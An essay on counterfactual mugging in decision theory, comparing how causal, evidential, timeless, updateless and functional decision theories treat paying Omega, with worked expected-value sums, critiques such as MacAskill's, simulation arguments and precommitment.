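# Counterfactual mugging and how far an agent should be updateless

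## Predictors, policies and priors: what the cases take for granted

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcome. After a coin lands tails, an honest and highly reliable predictor, called Omega in the literature, asks the agent for $100. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 if it expected the agent to pay on tails. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates Vladimir Nesov's introduction of the case to 19 March 2009. Much of the later discussion has taken place on the online forum LessWrong.

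An agent that acts on everything it now knows keeps its money, because the coin has landed and paying gains it nothing. An agent pays if it works out which rule would have been best to adopt before the toss and follows that rule. Such an agent is called updateless, because it does not revise the beliefs it uses to choose. An agent that chooses by its current beliefs is called updateful.

### Expected utility and evidence

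Utility is a number representing how much an agent values an outcome. In the sums below, one dollar counts as one unit. An act's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. For example, a ticket costs $4.20 and pays $9 if the second ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls is red. Before anyone draws, the second ball is as likely to be red as white, so the ticket is worth 0.5 × $9 = $4.50 on average, and a buyer expects to gain 30 cents.

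Now someone draws the first ball and keeps it out, and it is red. Four of the remaining nine balls are red, so the probability that the second is red falls from 1/2 to 4/9. Revising a probability on a piece of evidence in this way is conditioning. The general rule is Bayes' law, which Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, write as

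P(h|e) = P(e|h) × P(h) / P(e).

Here h is the hypothesis (the second ball is red), e is the evidence (the first ball was red), and P(h|e) is the probability of h given e, which is (4/9 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 4/9. The ticket is now worth $4, less than its price, so the agent should not buy it. If the first ball had been white, the ticket would have been worth $5 and the agent should have bought it. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it takes a given set of facts into account.

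### Newcomb's problem

The standard puzzle about a predictor is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and which is older than counterfactual mugging. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) specify that the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

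Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an act by what it is evidence for. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both boxes has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. An EDT agent therefore takes one box, and with these payoffs it would do so for any predictor more than 50.05% accurate.

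Causal decision theory (CDT) rates an act by what it causes. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, adds that this holds even when the act is a sign of bad outcomes that it does not cause. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has already acted, so the agent's choice cannot change whether the million is in the box. If p is the probability that it is there, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is, so a CDT agent takes both.

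In Newcomb's problem, CDT and EDT disagree about which connections between an act and the state of the world should count. How to treat observations is not at issue, because the agent has seen nothing that bears on what is in the opaque box. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, the agent has seen how the coin landed. CDT and EDT agents both condition on what they have seen, and in the usual telling both refuse to pay.

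### Acts and policies

A policy specifies what an agent does in each situation it might face. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) defines it as a mapping from observations to actions. In the urn case, where the agent decides whether to buy the ticket after the first ball is drawn, there are four policies: always buy, never buy, buy only after red, and buy only after white. An agent that chooses individual actions waits for the draw, conditions on the ball's colour, and compares buying with not buying. An agent that chooses policies ranks all four before the draw and then follows the highest-ranked one.

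Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the second procedure made general. Each policy f gets a score

EU(f) = Σ P(w) × U(f, w),

where the sum runs over every possible world w, P(w) is the prior probability of that world, and U(f, w) is the utility of what happens in w if the agent follows f. The agent adopts the policy with the highest score. Observations tell it which line of the policy applies, and they never change P. *SUDT*, a LessWrong post that reduces the theory to a toy version, sets it out in nearly this form.

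The idea comes from the computer engineer Wei Dai, whose *Towards a New Decision Theory* described it in August 2009 without yet using the name. Dai pictured the agent as an algorithm S that receives an input X, made up of all its memories and sense data, and returns an output Y. A possible world is a program that may run S. For each candidate Y, the agent works out how all these programs would run if S answered X with Y, and returns the Y with the best expected result.

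This procedure has no separate step of Bayesian updating. If a program never feeds X to S and does not depend on S's answer in any other way, it runs the same way whichever Y the agent picks. It therefore adds the same amount to every total, and the agent can leave it out without setting its probability to zero. But a world that the agent's observations rule out stays in the sum if something in it, such as a predictor, depends on the agent's answer.

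Most decisions involve no such thing, and in those the two procedures agree. In the urn case, always buying gains 30 cents on average. Buying only after white gains 80 cents half the time, or 40 cents on average. Buying only after red loses 10 cents on average, and never buying gains nothing. The best policy is to buy only after white, which is also what the agent that waits and conditions would do.

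A policy's expected utility is a sum over the observations the agent might make. Each observation o contributes P(o) times the expected utility, given o, of what the agent does there. If that contribution depends only on the act the policy assigns to o, the agent can maximise each term separately. The factor P(o) doesn't change the ranking of acts within a term, so the best policy assigns to o the same act that ordinary conditioning on o would recommend. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) uses the term "non-Newcomblike" for such environments, where the policy at one observation determines the agent's acts at that observation and no other.

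Because of the predictor in counterfactual mugging, the payoff on heads depends on what the agent's policy prescribes for tails, so the heads worlds and the tails worlds are no longer independent problems. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far*, a 2024 post on making UDT computable, describes this as a cross-branch effect, in which a decision affects a course of events that the agent is not in, because something there predicts what the agent would do.

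### Choosing the rule, and leaving observations out

An updateless agent differs from an ordinary one in two ways that are easy to confuse. It chooses a decision rule instead of a single act, and it does not condition on its observations. MacDermott and colleagues separate the two with a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts a million in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the million there, would take only that box.

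CDT and EDT agents both take both boxes. They can already see the million, so taking only one box would give them no useful evidence and would forfeit $1,000. The predictor foresees this and nearly always leaves the second box empty, so such agents average $11,000. An agent that could bind itself beforehand to leave the $1,000 whenever it sees the million would average 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, where the last term covers the rare case in which the predictor errs and the agent takes the $1,000. A CDT or EDT agent offered this precommitment in advance would accept it. MacDermott and colleagues then work out how an agent's calculation must change for it to act as though it had bound itself when it never did.

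They use a causal graph, a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. They add a node for the mechanism behind each variable, which for a decision is the agent's decision rule. The prediction depends on this rule, not on the act itself. (If it depended on the act, an agent could resolve to take one box if the million is missing and both if it is there, and every prediction would be false.) The rule therefore affects the payoff both through the act and through the prediction, which determines the contents of the box.

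An agent that reasons causally about its act sets the act in the graph and cuts the arrows leading into it. This leaves the prediction unchanged, so taking both boxes is $1,000 better whether or not the agent takes account of what it sees. If the agent chooses its rule instead, that choice can affect the payoff through both the act and the prediction. But if it also conditions on seeing the million, it treats the contents of the box as fixed, and taking both boxes is again $1,000 better. Only an agent that chooses its rule and does not condition on the observation compares $990,010 with $11,000. The original Newcomb problem has no observation to leave out, so choosing a rule rather than an act is enough to make a causal reasoner take one box.

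Dropping the observation is not enough, even for an agent that reasons evidentially and so treats its act as a sign of the rule behind it. Dai's first version of UDT took roughly this approach. It picked one output for the input at hand and rated that output by the prior. He later found a fault in it, which LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates with a coin. Someone shows the agent the result of a toss and offers it a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. Let q be the probability that the agent would say "$20" in that case, and suppose the agent treats that answer as independent of its present one. Then asking for $20 is worth 20q and asking for $10 is worth 10(1 − q). Whenever q is below one third, the agent asks for $10, and it may do so whichever way the coin lands.

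In Dai's correction of February 2010, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses the whole policy at once, so "$20 on both sides" is a single option and plainly the best. McAllister (2011) writes out both versions in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. The agent in the original version scores each output for the input it has received, while the agent in the corrected version scores each complete mapping from inputs to outputs, a calculation that does not depend on any input. The formula given earlier is the corrected version.

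None of this settles whether the agent that ends up richer has chosen more rationally. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a close relative of UDT, defends taking both transparent boxes because doing so guarantees $1,000 more than the alternative, even though most people who do it leave with only $1,000. Soares and Fallenstein reply in effect that an agent choosing policies can always adopt the policy of conditioning, while an agent that conditions cannot always imitate the best policy. That is correct, but it judges policies by the prior. An agent that has already seen the million, or seen the coin land tails, can answer that it now has information its prior did not include. The two camps mainly disagree about whether to judge the choice by the prior or by what the agent now knows.

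The formula also makes an assumption about what the agent wants, since it counts utility in worlds the agent knows are not its own. A reader of *SUDT* objected that someone who cares only about the world he is in would assign the same utility to every outcome elsewhere, and so would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging even by the updateless formula. The author agreed that changing the utilities in this case has exactly the same effect as updating, but replied that the agent's values are part of the problem statement. On that reading, the standard cases stipulate an agent that values a dollar equally on heads and on tails.

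### Uncertainty about mathematics, and the age of the prior

So far, the worlds in the sum have differed in how a coin fell or which ball came out. An agent can also be unsure of things that follow from what it already knows. It may know the definition of pi and have a program that computes the digits, but not know whether the trillionth digit is even because it hasn't run the program. Until it does, one half is a sensible probability. Demski and Garrabrant call this logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory can't represent it, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1 from the start. Dai left the problem open in 2009 and gave his agent a "mathematical intuition" as a placeholder for whatever would supply such probabilities.

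This raises the question of which facts an agent should be updateless about. If it should keep using a prior in which the coin might have landed heads, it is not obvious whether it should also keep using one in which the digit might have been odd, after computing that the digit is even. Unlike the coin flip, the digit could not have turned out differently, so an agent that stays updateless about it gives weight to an impossible world. Extending updatelessness to such facts is called logical updatelessness, which Demski and Garrabrant list among the open problems of decision theory.

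The other question is when to fix the prior. The formula needs a prior P but doesn't specify the time from which to take it. Demski and Garrabrant observe that UDT makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every situation, which a limited agent cannot do. Even when an agent can list the situations, there are soon too many policies to consider. An agent that will see ten yes-or-no signals and then make one yes-or-no choice faces 1,024 situations and 2 to the power of 1,024 policies, a number with 309 digits. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* criticizes discussions of UDT for putting a vast amount of information about the environment into the prior without explaining how it got there. An agent could fix its prior later, when it has learned more. But if it waits until it has seen the coin land tails, its prior gives heads a probability of zero, and the best policy by that prior is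 to refuse to pay.

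## The original case: asked for $100 after the coin has landed tails

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) introduced the case. A coin has landed tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, provided it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. Omega can make this prediction even when the coin lands heads and it never asks for the money. The agent's decision now will change nothing else in the world.

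Nesov adds conditions that remove the more ordinary reasons for paying. The agent hears of the deal only after the toss, so it couldn't have bound itself by contract. It will never meet Omega again, so paying can't earn it anything later. Nesov also makes the coin deterministic, so that it lands tails in almost all worlds, and tells the agent not to care about the rest. If the toss were a quantum event, then on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, each possible outcome would happen in some branch of reality. Other versions of the agent would really be receiving $10,000, and the $100 might look like the price of their winnings.

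A commenter under *Counterfactual mugging* proposed a version meant to be more realistic, which shows why these conditions matter. A lottery sells $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two tickets are left, one of them the winner. You are away, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Two readers agreed that you owe it to him, one because the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But Bob is a friend whose favours you will want again, and nothing suggests that he would have kept the winnings from you if you were unwilling to repay him. In the original case, the agent has no such tie to Omega, and its prize on heads depends entirely on what it would do on tails.

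The idea is older than Nesov's post. Another comment on the post quotes a 2007 report by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran of a case he had heard from Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. Each day a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god. The traveller may give a beggar a penny, and a god gives the traveller a gold coin only if the traveller would have given the penny had a beggar been there instead. Von Korff's rule was to plan all one's future decisions to maximise expected utility as it looks now, and then stick to the plan, so the traveller gives the penny. He added that if people could get food in no other way, they would see the generous doing well, and generosity would spread. In Nesov's version the deal happens only once, so nobody could learn that lesson from it.

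### The sum, and a predictor that errs

Judged before the toss, refusing is worth $0, because no money changes hands on either side of the coin. Paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

This assumes that Omega is always right. Let a be the probability that it predicts correctly, whichever kind of agent it faces. On heads, an agent that would pay gets the $10,000 with probability a. An agent that would refuse gets it with probability 1 − a, when Omega mistakes it for a payer. The two policies are then worth

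EU(pay) = 0.5 × a × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $5,000a − $50,

EU(refuse) = 0.5 × (1 − a) × $10,000 = $5,000 − $5,000a.

Paying is better on average when $10,000a is more than $5,050, so Omega's accuracy, a, must be above 0.505. At 99% accuracy, paying is worth $4,900 and refusing $50. If Omega guesses at random, paying is worth $2,450 and refusing $2,500. The $50 difference comes from paying $100 half the time.

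For a payment c and a prize R, the threshold for Omega's accuracy is 1/2 + c/(2R). The same formula gives the 50.05% for Newcomb's problem, where taking one box costs $1,000 and the prize is $1 million. If Omega errs more often about one kind of agent than the other, paying is better by the prior when the probability that Omega predicts payment is more than one percentage point higher for a payer than for a refuser. An attentive acquaintance might predict that well. One of Nesov's commenters pointed out that people already predict with great confidence whether a colleague will turn up for work tomorrow.

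The problem has to stipulate that Omega is honest, because anyone can tell Omega's story. Suppose that for every honest Omega that tosses a coin, the agent expects to meet k swindlers who always claim the coin landed tails, and that it can't tell them apart. Paying everyone who tells the story then gains an average of $4,950 − $100 × k for each honest Omega, which is positive if k is less than 49.5. In Nesov's case k is zero, since the agent knows that this is Omega.

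### Where each theory drops the rewarded branch

Nobody disputes the sum made before the toss. The theories part over how much weight the rewarded branch should have once the agent knows that the coin landed tails. Let w be the probability of heads that an agent uses when it compares its options, and suppose that it treats its choice as settling what a perfect Omega would have predicted. Then paying beats refusing by

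$10,000w − $100(1 − w).

This is $4,950 when w is one half and −$100 when w is zero. The two options are equal when w is 100/10,100, or just under 1%.

A CDT agent has seen tails, so its w is zero. Even if it still gave heads some probability, it would ignore the $10,000. Paying after the toss has no causal effect on Omega's earlier reasoning, so the agent would see no way for its payment to raise the chance of the prize.

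That second obstacle does not stop an EDT agent, because paying is good evidence that Omega would have expected it to pay, and so that it would have received $10,000 if the coin had landed heads. It still refuses, because it knows the coin landed tails and therefore multiplies the $10,000 by a probability of zero.

Under timeless decision theory (TDT), developed by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the agent also refuses to pay, though the reasoning differs. His *Timeless Decision Theory* extends the causal graph to represent several processes that carry out the same computation, with the agent as one of them. As his *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* summarises it, the agent chooses as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it embodies. A predictor that works out the same computation gets the same output, so a TDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. In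 the mugging, the agent recognises that choosing "pay" determines both its own action and what Omega would have predicted. But it conditions the rest of the graph on what it has seen, including the coin, so the prize again has a probability of zero. Yudkowsky thought that the agent should pay, but conceded in 2009 that he had no general theory by which it would.

A UDT agent keeps w at one half and pays. Demski and Garrabrant call what it does here an observation counterfactual, imagining how things would be if one had observed something else. An action counterfactual instead concerns what would follow from doing something else. CDT, EDT and TDT differ over action counterfactuals, but that difference doesn't matter here once all three have conditioned on tails.

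Even a UDT agent refuses to pay if its prior rules out heads. A commenter on Nesov's post gave the example of an agent built for a world where the coin lands tails.

### The objection from a certain loss

The agent knows that the coin landed tails. Paying would make it $100 poorer and have no other effect. One reader of Nesov's post argued for refusing. He said he would have agreed to pay while heads and tails were equally likely, but has no reason to now that tails is certain.

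In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill states this thought as a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If a decision-maker is certain which state of the world she is in and what each action would yield in it, she should choose the action with the highest utility. MacAskill thinks that any plausible decision theory must respect this, since expected utility has nothing to average over when there is no uncertainty. He also anticipates the reply that nobody should be completely certain of a fact about the world, and says that a similar principle could apply to near-certainty.

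MacAskill criticizes functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed and which resembles UDT, using a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb in the left box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times, and she left a note saying that she predicted "right". An FDT agent takes the left box. Judged by the probabilities before the agent sees the bomb, a policy of going left saves $100 almost every time, and it is the better policy unless burning to death is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as losing $100. MacAskill finds this choice absurd because the agent can see the bomb. FDT was still disputed in June 2026, when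 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog attacked it in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* and remarked that hardly any academic decision theorists accept it.

Counterfactual mugging is a milder case than Bomb, but in one way it is harder to defend paying in the mugging than going left in Bomb. Defenders of going left can point out that agents disposed to do so almost never find a bomb there. In the mugging, Omega asks for $100 whenever the coin lands tails, whatever the agent's policy, so half of the agents disposed to pay lose $100 and get nothing for it.

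Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, replies to MacAskill in the comments on the critique. He argues that anyone who poses a decision problem should have in mind a definite way of putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's construction. The construction supplies the probabilities, and a good policy is one that does well under those probabilities. In the mugging, the construction is a fair coin toss followed by Omega's rule. The scene after tails is one part of that construction, and a policy of paying earns $4,950 on average over the whole.

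MacAskill had already objected to judging choices by the prior. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have now tasted both and prefer hummus. He says that avocado is the best choice by your prior, yet you should obviously eat the hummus. Demski rightly replies that we should compare policies instead. If the prior probability of preferring avocado was, say, 60%, then always choosing avocado gives you your favourite 60% of the time, while eating whichever you turn out to prefer gives it to you every time. The second policy is better by the prior too, and following it means eating the hummus. As with the urn, nothing in the world where you prefer avocado depends on what you do in the world where you prefer hummus. The sandwich case therefore gives no reason to reject the prior in the mugging, where what happens in one world does depend on what you do in the other.

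His point about constructions is less decisive. It explains how to rate agents that will go through the whole procedure, including the coin toss. The agent in Nesov's story has already been through the toss, so it can ask why the evaluation should start before the toss rather than after it. Demski answers that the description includes outcomes that might have happened, so the expected value should include their probabilities. Someone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs will say that the description includes those outcomes only as background about what could have happened, so they shouldn't count in the agent's decision now.

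Asking which agents end up better off doesn't settle the matter either. *On Functional Decision Theory* explains that Yudkowsky and Soares want to judge how rational a way of choosing is by how good it is for the agent. Suppose a thousand payers and a thousand refusers each face a perfect Omega once, and exactly half the coins in each group land heads. The payers gain $4.95 million in total and the refusers gain nothing. But among the agents Omega asks for money, every payer ends up $100 worse off than every refuser. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box usually end up richer than people who take both. Here the payers come out ahead only if the count includes agents who saw heads, and the dispute is over whether those agents matter to one who has seen tails.

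The same difficulty affects an appeal to regret in the comments on Nesov's post. If the coin had landed heads and Omega had told you that it would have given you $10,000 but found that you would have refused it $100, you would wish you had been the sort of person who pays. But a payer who sees tails may equally wish to have been the sort who refuses. The first regret involves a hundred times as much money, which favours paying if both regrets count. Counting both requires giving heads some weight after seeing tails.

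A related objection is that the rewarded branch does not exist. With Nesov's deterministic coin it never could have, and the probability of one half reflects only what people did not know beforehand. The payer's best reply is that an updateless agent does not need to believe in the branch. It has the same beliefs as everyone else about how the coin landed, and it would bet on tails at any odds if the bet had no effect in other branches. It uses the probability of one half only to rank policies. This reply is consistent, but it gives an agent that cares only about what is real no reason to rank policies that way. As the discussion of *SUDT* showed, such an agent can refuse to pay without any arithmetic mistake.

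MacAskill's compromise, which he calls Global CDT, assesses acts by their effects and dispositions by theirs, so it can be right to be a certain sort of person and still wrong to perform some of the acts that person performs. Assessed before the toss, paying the mugger would be an irrational act that comes from a good disposition. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (July 2026) argues in a note that this compromise fails after the toss. Once the agent has learned that the coin landed tails, and that a deterministic coin could not have landed otherwise, the disposition to pay has no good effects left to count, so Global CDT rates both the act and the disposition as mistakes.

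*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, another post from July 2026, traces the deadlock to Omega's kind of prediction. Omega acts on what someone would have done in a situation that may never arise, and the post argues that such a predictor is in effect another player in a game, where it is normal to follow a policy that loses in one branch because it wins more in others. The post observes that critics judge the branch while defenders judge the policy, and doubts that the word "rational" can settle who is right. That seems correct for the mugging. Guaranteed Payoffs is plausible as a rule for choosing acts but false as a rule for choosing policies by the prior, and people who differ over which question matters more will keep disagreeing about the $100.

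### Whether the agent might be Omega's simulation

One defence of paying accepts Guaranteed Payoffs but denies that the agent is certain of anything. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (August 2025) introduces it with a case called Identical Rooms. An agent wakes in one of two indistinguishable white rooms, with no memory of how it got there. Omega says it chose the room by tossing a coin, and offers the agent a box. The box holds $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking the box is worth $4,950 on average, so the agent should take it. The agent cannot know how the coin landed, so it is pointless to ask whether it should take the box "given tails".

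According to the post, counterfactual mugging has the same structure if Omega makes its predictions by simulating people. When the coin lands heads, Omega runs a simulation in which a copy of itself tells a copy of the agent that the coin landed tails. An agent who hears this may be the real one after tails or the simulated one after heads. If the two are equally likely, w is again one half. And if the simulated agent cares about the real one's money, even a CDT agent will pay, because paying in the simulation causes Omega to give the real agent the prize.

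This would be a complete answer to the objection from a certain loss, but it needs several things that Nesov's story doesn't supply. The simulation must be so detailed that the agent can't tell it from life. The simulated agent has to want money for someone else, or regard the real agent as itself. Omega's honesty is also awkward, since in the simulation it says that the coin landed tails when the real coin landed heads. (A defender can answer that the simulation works out what would happen on tails, and that within it the coin did land tails.)

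Above all, Omega may not simulate anyone. One commenter on Nesov's post suggested that it could predict the agent just by checking which decision theory the agent follows. A reader of the August 2025 post raised the same point about Bomb, where the predictor might analyse the agent's brain instead of running a copy. He thought FDT would still recommend the left-hand box, but the agent would no longer have any particular reason to suspect that it was simulated. Another commenter replied that FDT had never required the agent to reason about simulations. If that is right, FDT's case for paying has to rest on the argument about policies, and the agent who pays does so knowing that the coin landed tails.

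The simulation argument can also give the wrong answer when Omega does run simulations. Change the amounts, so that Omega asks for $101 on tails and pays predicted payers only $100 on heads. By the prior, paying is a bad policy:

0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $101 = −$0.50.

Over a thousand rounds a payer should expect to lose $500. Now suppose that on heads Omega runs two simulations where one would do. An agent that counts the places it might be finds three, two of them simulated, and concludes that it is a simulation with probability 2/3. It then values paying at

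2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33,

and pays. Omega could make almost any losing deal look attractive by running more copies.

The natural repair is to credit each of the two simulations with half the prize, since together they earn only one. Paying is then worth 2/3 × $50 − 1/3 × $101, or about −$0.33, so the agent refuses. With n simulations, a prize R and a payment c, the repaired sum is (R − c)/(n + 1), which always has the same sign as the (R − c)/2 that the prior gives. The repair works, but it does so by cancelling the effect of the number of simulations on the ranking, which leaves the ranking that a UDT agent reaches without counting them.

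A second variation separates being simulated from being predicted. The amounts are the same as in the original case, but Omega predicts without simulating the agent. Instead, whenever the coin lands heads, the agent's friend Bill, who has no money and no influence over Omega, runs a simulation in which the agent hears Omega ask for $100. The agent can therefore no longer be sure that the coin landed tails. A CDT agent still refuses, because paying costs $100 if it is real and achieves nothing if it is in Bill's simulation. An EDT agent now pays, because there is an even chance that the coin landed heads, and paying is evidence that Omega predicted this and handed over the $10,000.

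Bill doesn't change what any policy earns, so an agent that pays still makes $4,950 on average. Yet for an EDT agent, his hobby determines whether paying is rational, which is hard to accept. Thinking about simulations may help someone see why a prediction links the two branches, but the payoffs depend on the prediction, not on how it is made.

### From a few copies asked to none

The disagreement is easier to locate in a version without a predictor. Ten identical copies of an agent share a bank account. Omega tosses a fair coin and gives a green marble to nine copies on tails, or to one on heads. It then offers the copies with green marbles a single deal, under which the account loses $1 on tails and gains $5 on heads. Because the copies are identical, they all give the same answer. This version is based on a puzzle known on LessWrong as Psy-Kosh's problem, after the user who devised it.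 Counterfactual mugging is the limiting case of Psy-Kosh's problem.

Before anyone has a marble, the policy of accepting is worth 0.5 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = $2. Marbles are nine times as common on tails, so a copy that conditions on holding one gives tails a probability of 0.9 and values the deal at 0.1 × $5 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.40. Every copy reasons this way and refuses, so the account misses an average gain of $2. All the copies are real, and at least one of them gets to choose whichever way the coin lands.

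Now raise the number of copies to a thousand, with 999 marbles on tails and one on heads. Accepting is still worth $2 by the prior, but a copy with a marble is 99.9% sure that the coin landed tails. At the end of the series every copy gets a marble on tails and none does on heads. Omega can then offer the deal on heads only by working out what the copies would have said, and this is counterfactual mugging with smaller sums. (With Nesov's $100 and $10,000, updating on the marble leads to refusal only when the probability of heads falls below the break-even point of just under 1%.)

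Until that last step, a copy that updates can avoid the loss. Suppose Omega acts on the answer of one marble-holder picked at random. With ten copies, a given holder's answer has a one in nine chance of counting on tails and is certain to count on heads. The copy multiplies the probability of each outcome by the chance that its own answer counts, which gives 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1 for tails and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for heads. The two are equal again, as they were before the marbles, so the copy accepts. With a thousand copies, the weights are 0.001 each. This correction works however rare the marbles are on heads, as long as there is at least one.

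When no copy holds a marble on heads, heads has a weight of zero and there is nothing left to correct. An agent that reasons this way accepts the deal while a single copy out of a thousand, or a million, holds a marble on heads, and refuses once that marble is gone, even though each policy earns the account the same amount as before. People who would pay Omega can fairly ask why the verdict should change there. People who would refuse can answer that everyone with a marble becomes certain at that point that the coin landed tails, and that Guaranteed Payoffs is about such certainty. But then they can't also adopt the version for near-certainty that MacAskill suggests. That version would require a copy that is 99.9% sure of tails to turn down the deal, and the thousand copies would lose an average of $2 that they could have had by accepting.

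## A chance to bind oneself before the toss

Suppose that Omega explains the deal before it tosses the coin and lets the agent sign a contract to pay the $100 if the coin lands tails. Omega then makes its prediction, knowing whether the agent has signed. CDT and EDT agents both sign. Neither has seen the coin land, so both give heads a probability of one half. They value signing at $4,950, as in the original case, and not signing at $0. The CDT agent counts on the signature to cause Omega to expect payment, while the EDT agent treats it as evidence that Omega will expect payment.

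Either agent would even buy the contract, for up to $4,950 if Omega never errs and up to $4,850 if Omega is right 99% of the time. In the second case, a payer makes $4,900 on average and a refuser makes $50.

The agent could get the same result by rewriting its own decision rule so that it pays when asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes both remedies for people who foresee that their later choices will serve them badly. They can arrange outside incentives, or cause themselves to reason or choose differently. A contract that fines the agent $500 for refusing leaves its decision rule unchanged, and after tails the agent pays because $100 is less than $500. An agent that has rewritten its rule pays the $100 without facing a fine, though under its old rule it would have refused.

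For a CDT agent, the timing of the prediction matters. If Omega made its prediction last week, signing today cannot affect it. Signing would cost the agent $50 on average whatever Omega predicted, so it doesn't sign. An EDT agent signs anyway, since its signature is evidence of what Omega predicted. Christopher Meacham makes the same point in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) about a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor acts before the agent is born. So a CDT agent that can rewrite itself becomes one that pays only predictors who examine it after the rewrite.

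### From being bound to acting as if bound

Nesov's agent hears of the deal only after the toss, so it never had this chance. One argument for paying holds that this should make no difference:

1. Before the toss, a policy of paying on tails is worth $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth nothing.
2. An agent that can bind itself to the better policy before the toss ought to do so.
3. An agent that hears of the deal only after tails faces the same coin, the same sums and the same predictor as one that could have bound itself.
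4. An agent ought to do whatever it would rationally have bound itself to do, even if it never had the chance.
5. So the agent that hears of the deal only after tails ought to pay.

Premise 1 is arithmetic, and premise 3 only describes the case. CDT and EDT both accept premise 2 if Omega has not yet made its prediction. Premise 4 is the weak step, because the others don't support it. The agent signed for an even chance of $10,000, and that chance is gone once the coin has landed tails. A bound agent then pays because of its contract or its new rule, but an unbound agent has neither.

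Other cases show that premise 4 can't be a general truth about rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia retells one by Derek Parfit, based on an idea of Thomas Schelling's. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe, and the man expects the robber to kill them all even if he opens it. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational and begins to rave that the robber should go ahead. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's only sensible course is to leave before the police arrive. Taking the drug was rational, but it doesn't follow that the raving was. A defender of premise 4 may answer that a sober man who could rave convincingly ought to do that too. Perhaps he ought, but only because his raving would drive the robber away, and paying Omega after tails has no such good effect.

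Meacham argues against an opposing argument by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne (2004). In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her. If she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. No single piece changes whether she takes finitely or infinitely many, so under both CDT and EDT she should take each piece as it is offered. She then gets the whole apple but loses Eden, for a total of 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would get nearly all the apple and stay in Eden. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that the case shows the value of being able to bind oneself and reveals no fault in decision theory.

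Meacham replies that adding a binding option to a problem makes it a different problem. If a theory gives Eve bad advice when she can't bind herself, we can't defend it by saying that she would have done well in some other situation. This counts against a CDT agent that blames its missed $4,950 on the lack of a contract. But it also counts against premise 4, which applies a verdict from a problem with a contract to a problem without one.

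### Three ways to plan ahead

Philosophers of dynamic choice, who study decisions spread over time, distinguish three ways of planning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates them with Ulysses, who must sail past the sirens. He would most like to stay untied, hear them sing and then go home, but he knows that their song will make him want to stay with them. A naive chooser assumes it can follow any plan, so a naive Ulysses sails untied and never gets home. A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will want at each later stage and plans around that, so a sophisticated Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast. A resolute chooser sticks to the plan that looked best at the start.

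Suppose the contract costs $1,000 whichever way the coin lands, and Omega never errs. The naive agent doesn't buy it, because it plans to pay on tails and expects that plan to work just as well without the fee. But if the coin lands tails, it prefers to keep the $100. Omega foresaw this, so the agent would have got nothing on heads either. The sophisticated agent knows that it would refuse to pay without the contract, so it buys the contract. The resolute agent doesn't buy it, but pays the $100 when asked.

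| Kind of chooser | Average result if a contract is on sale | Average result if none is |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | $0: does not buy, then refuses on tails | $0: means to pay, then refuses |
| Sophisticated | $3,950: buys and pays | $0: expects to refuse, and does |
| Resolute | $4,950: does not buy, and pays on tails | $4,950: pays on tails |

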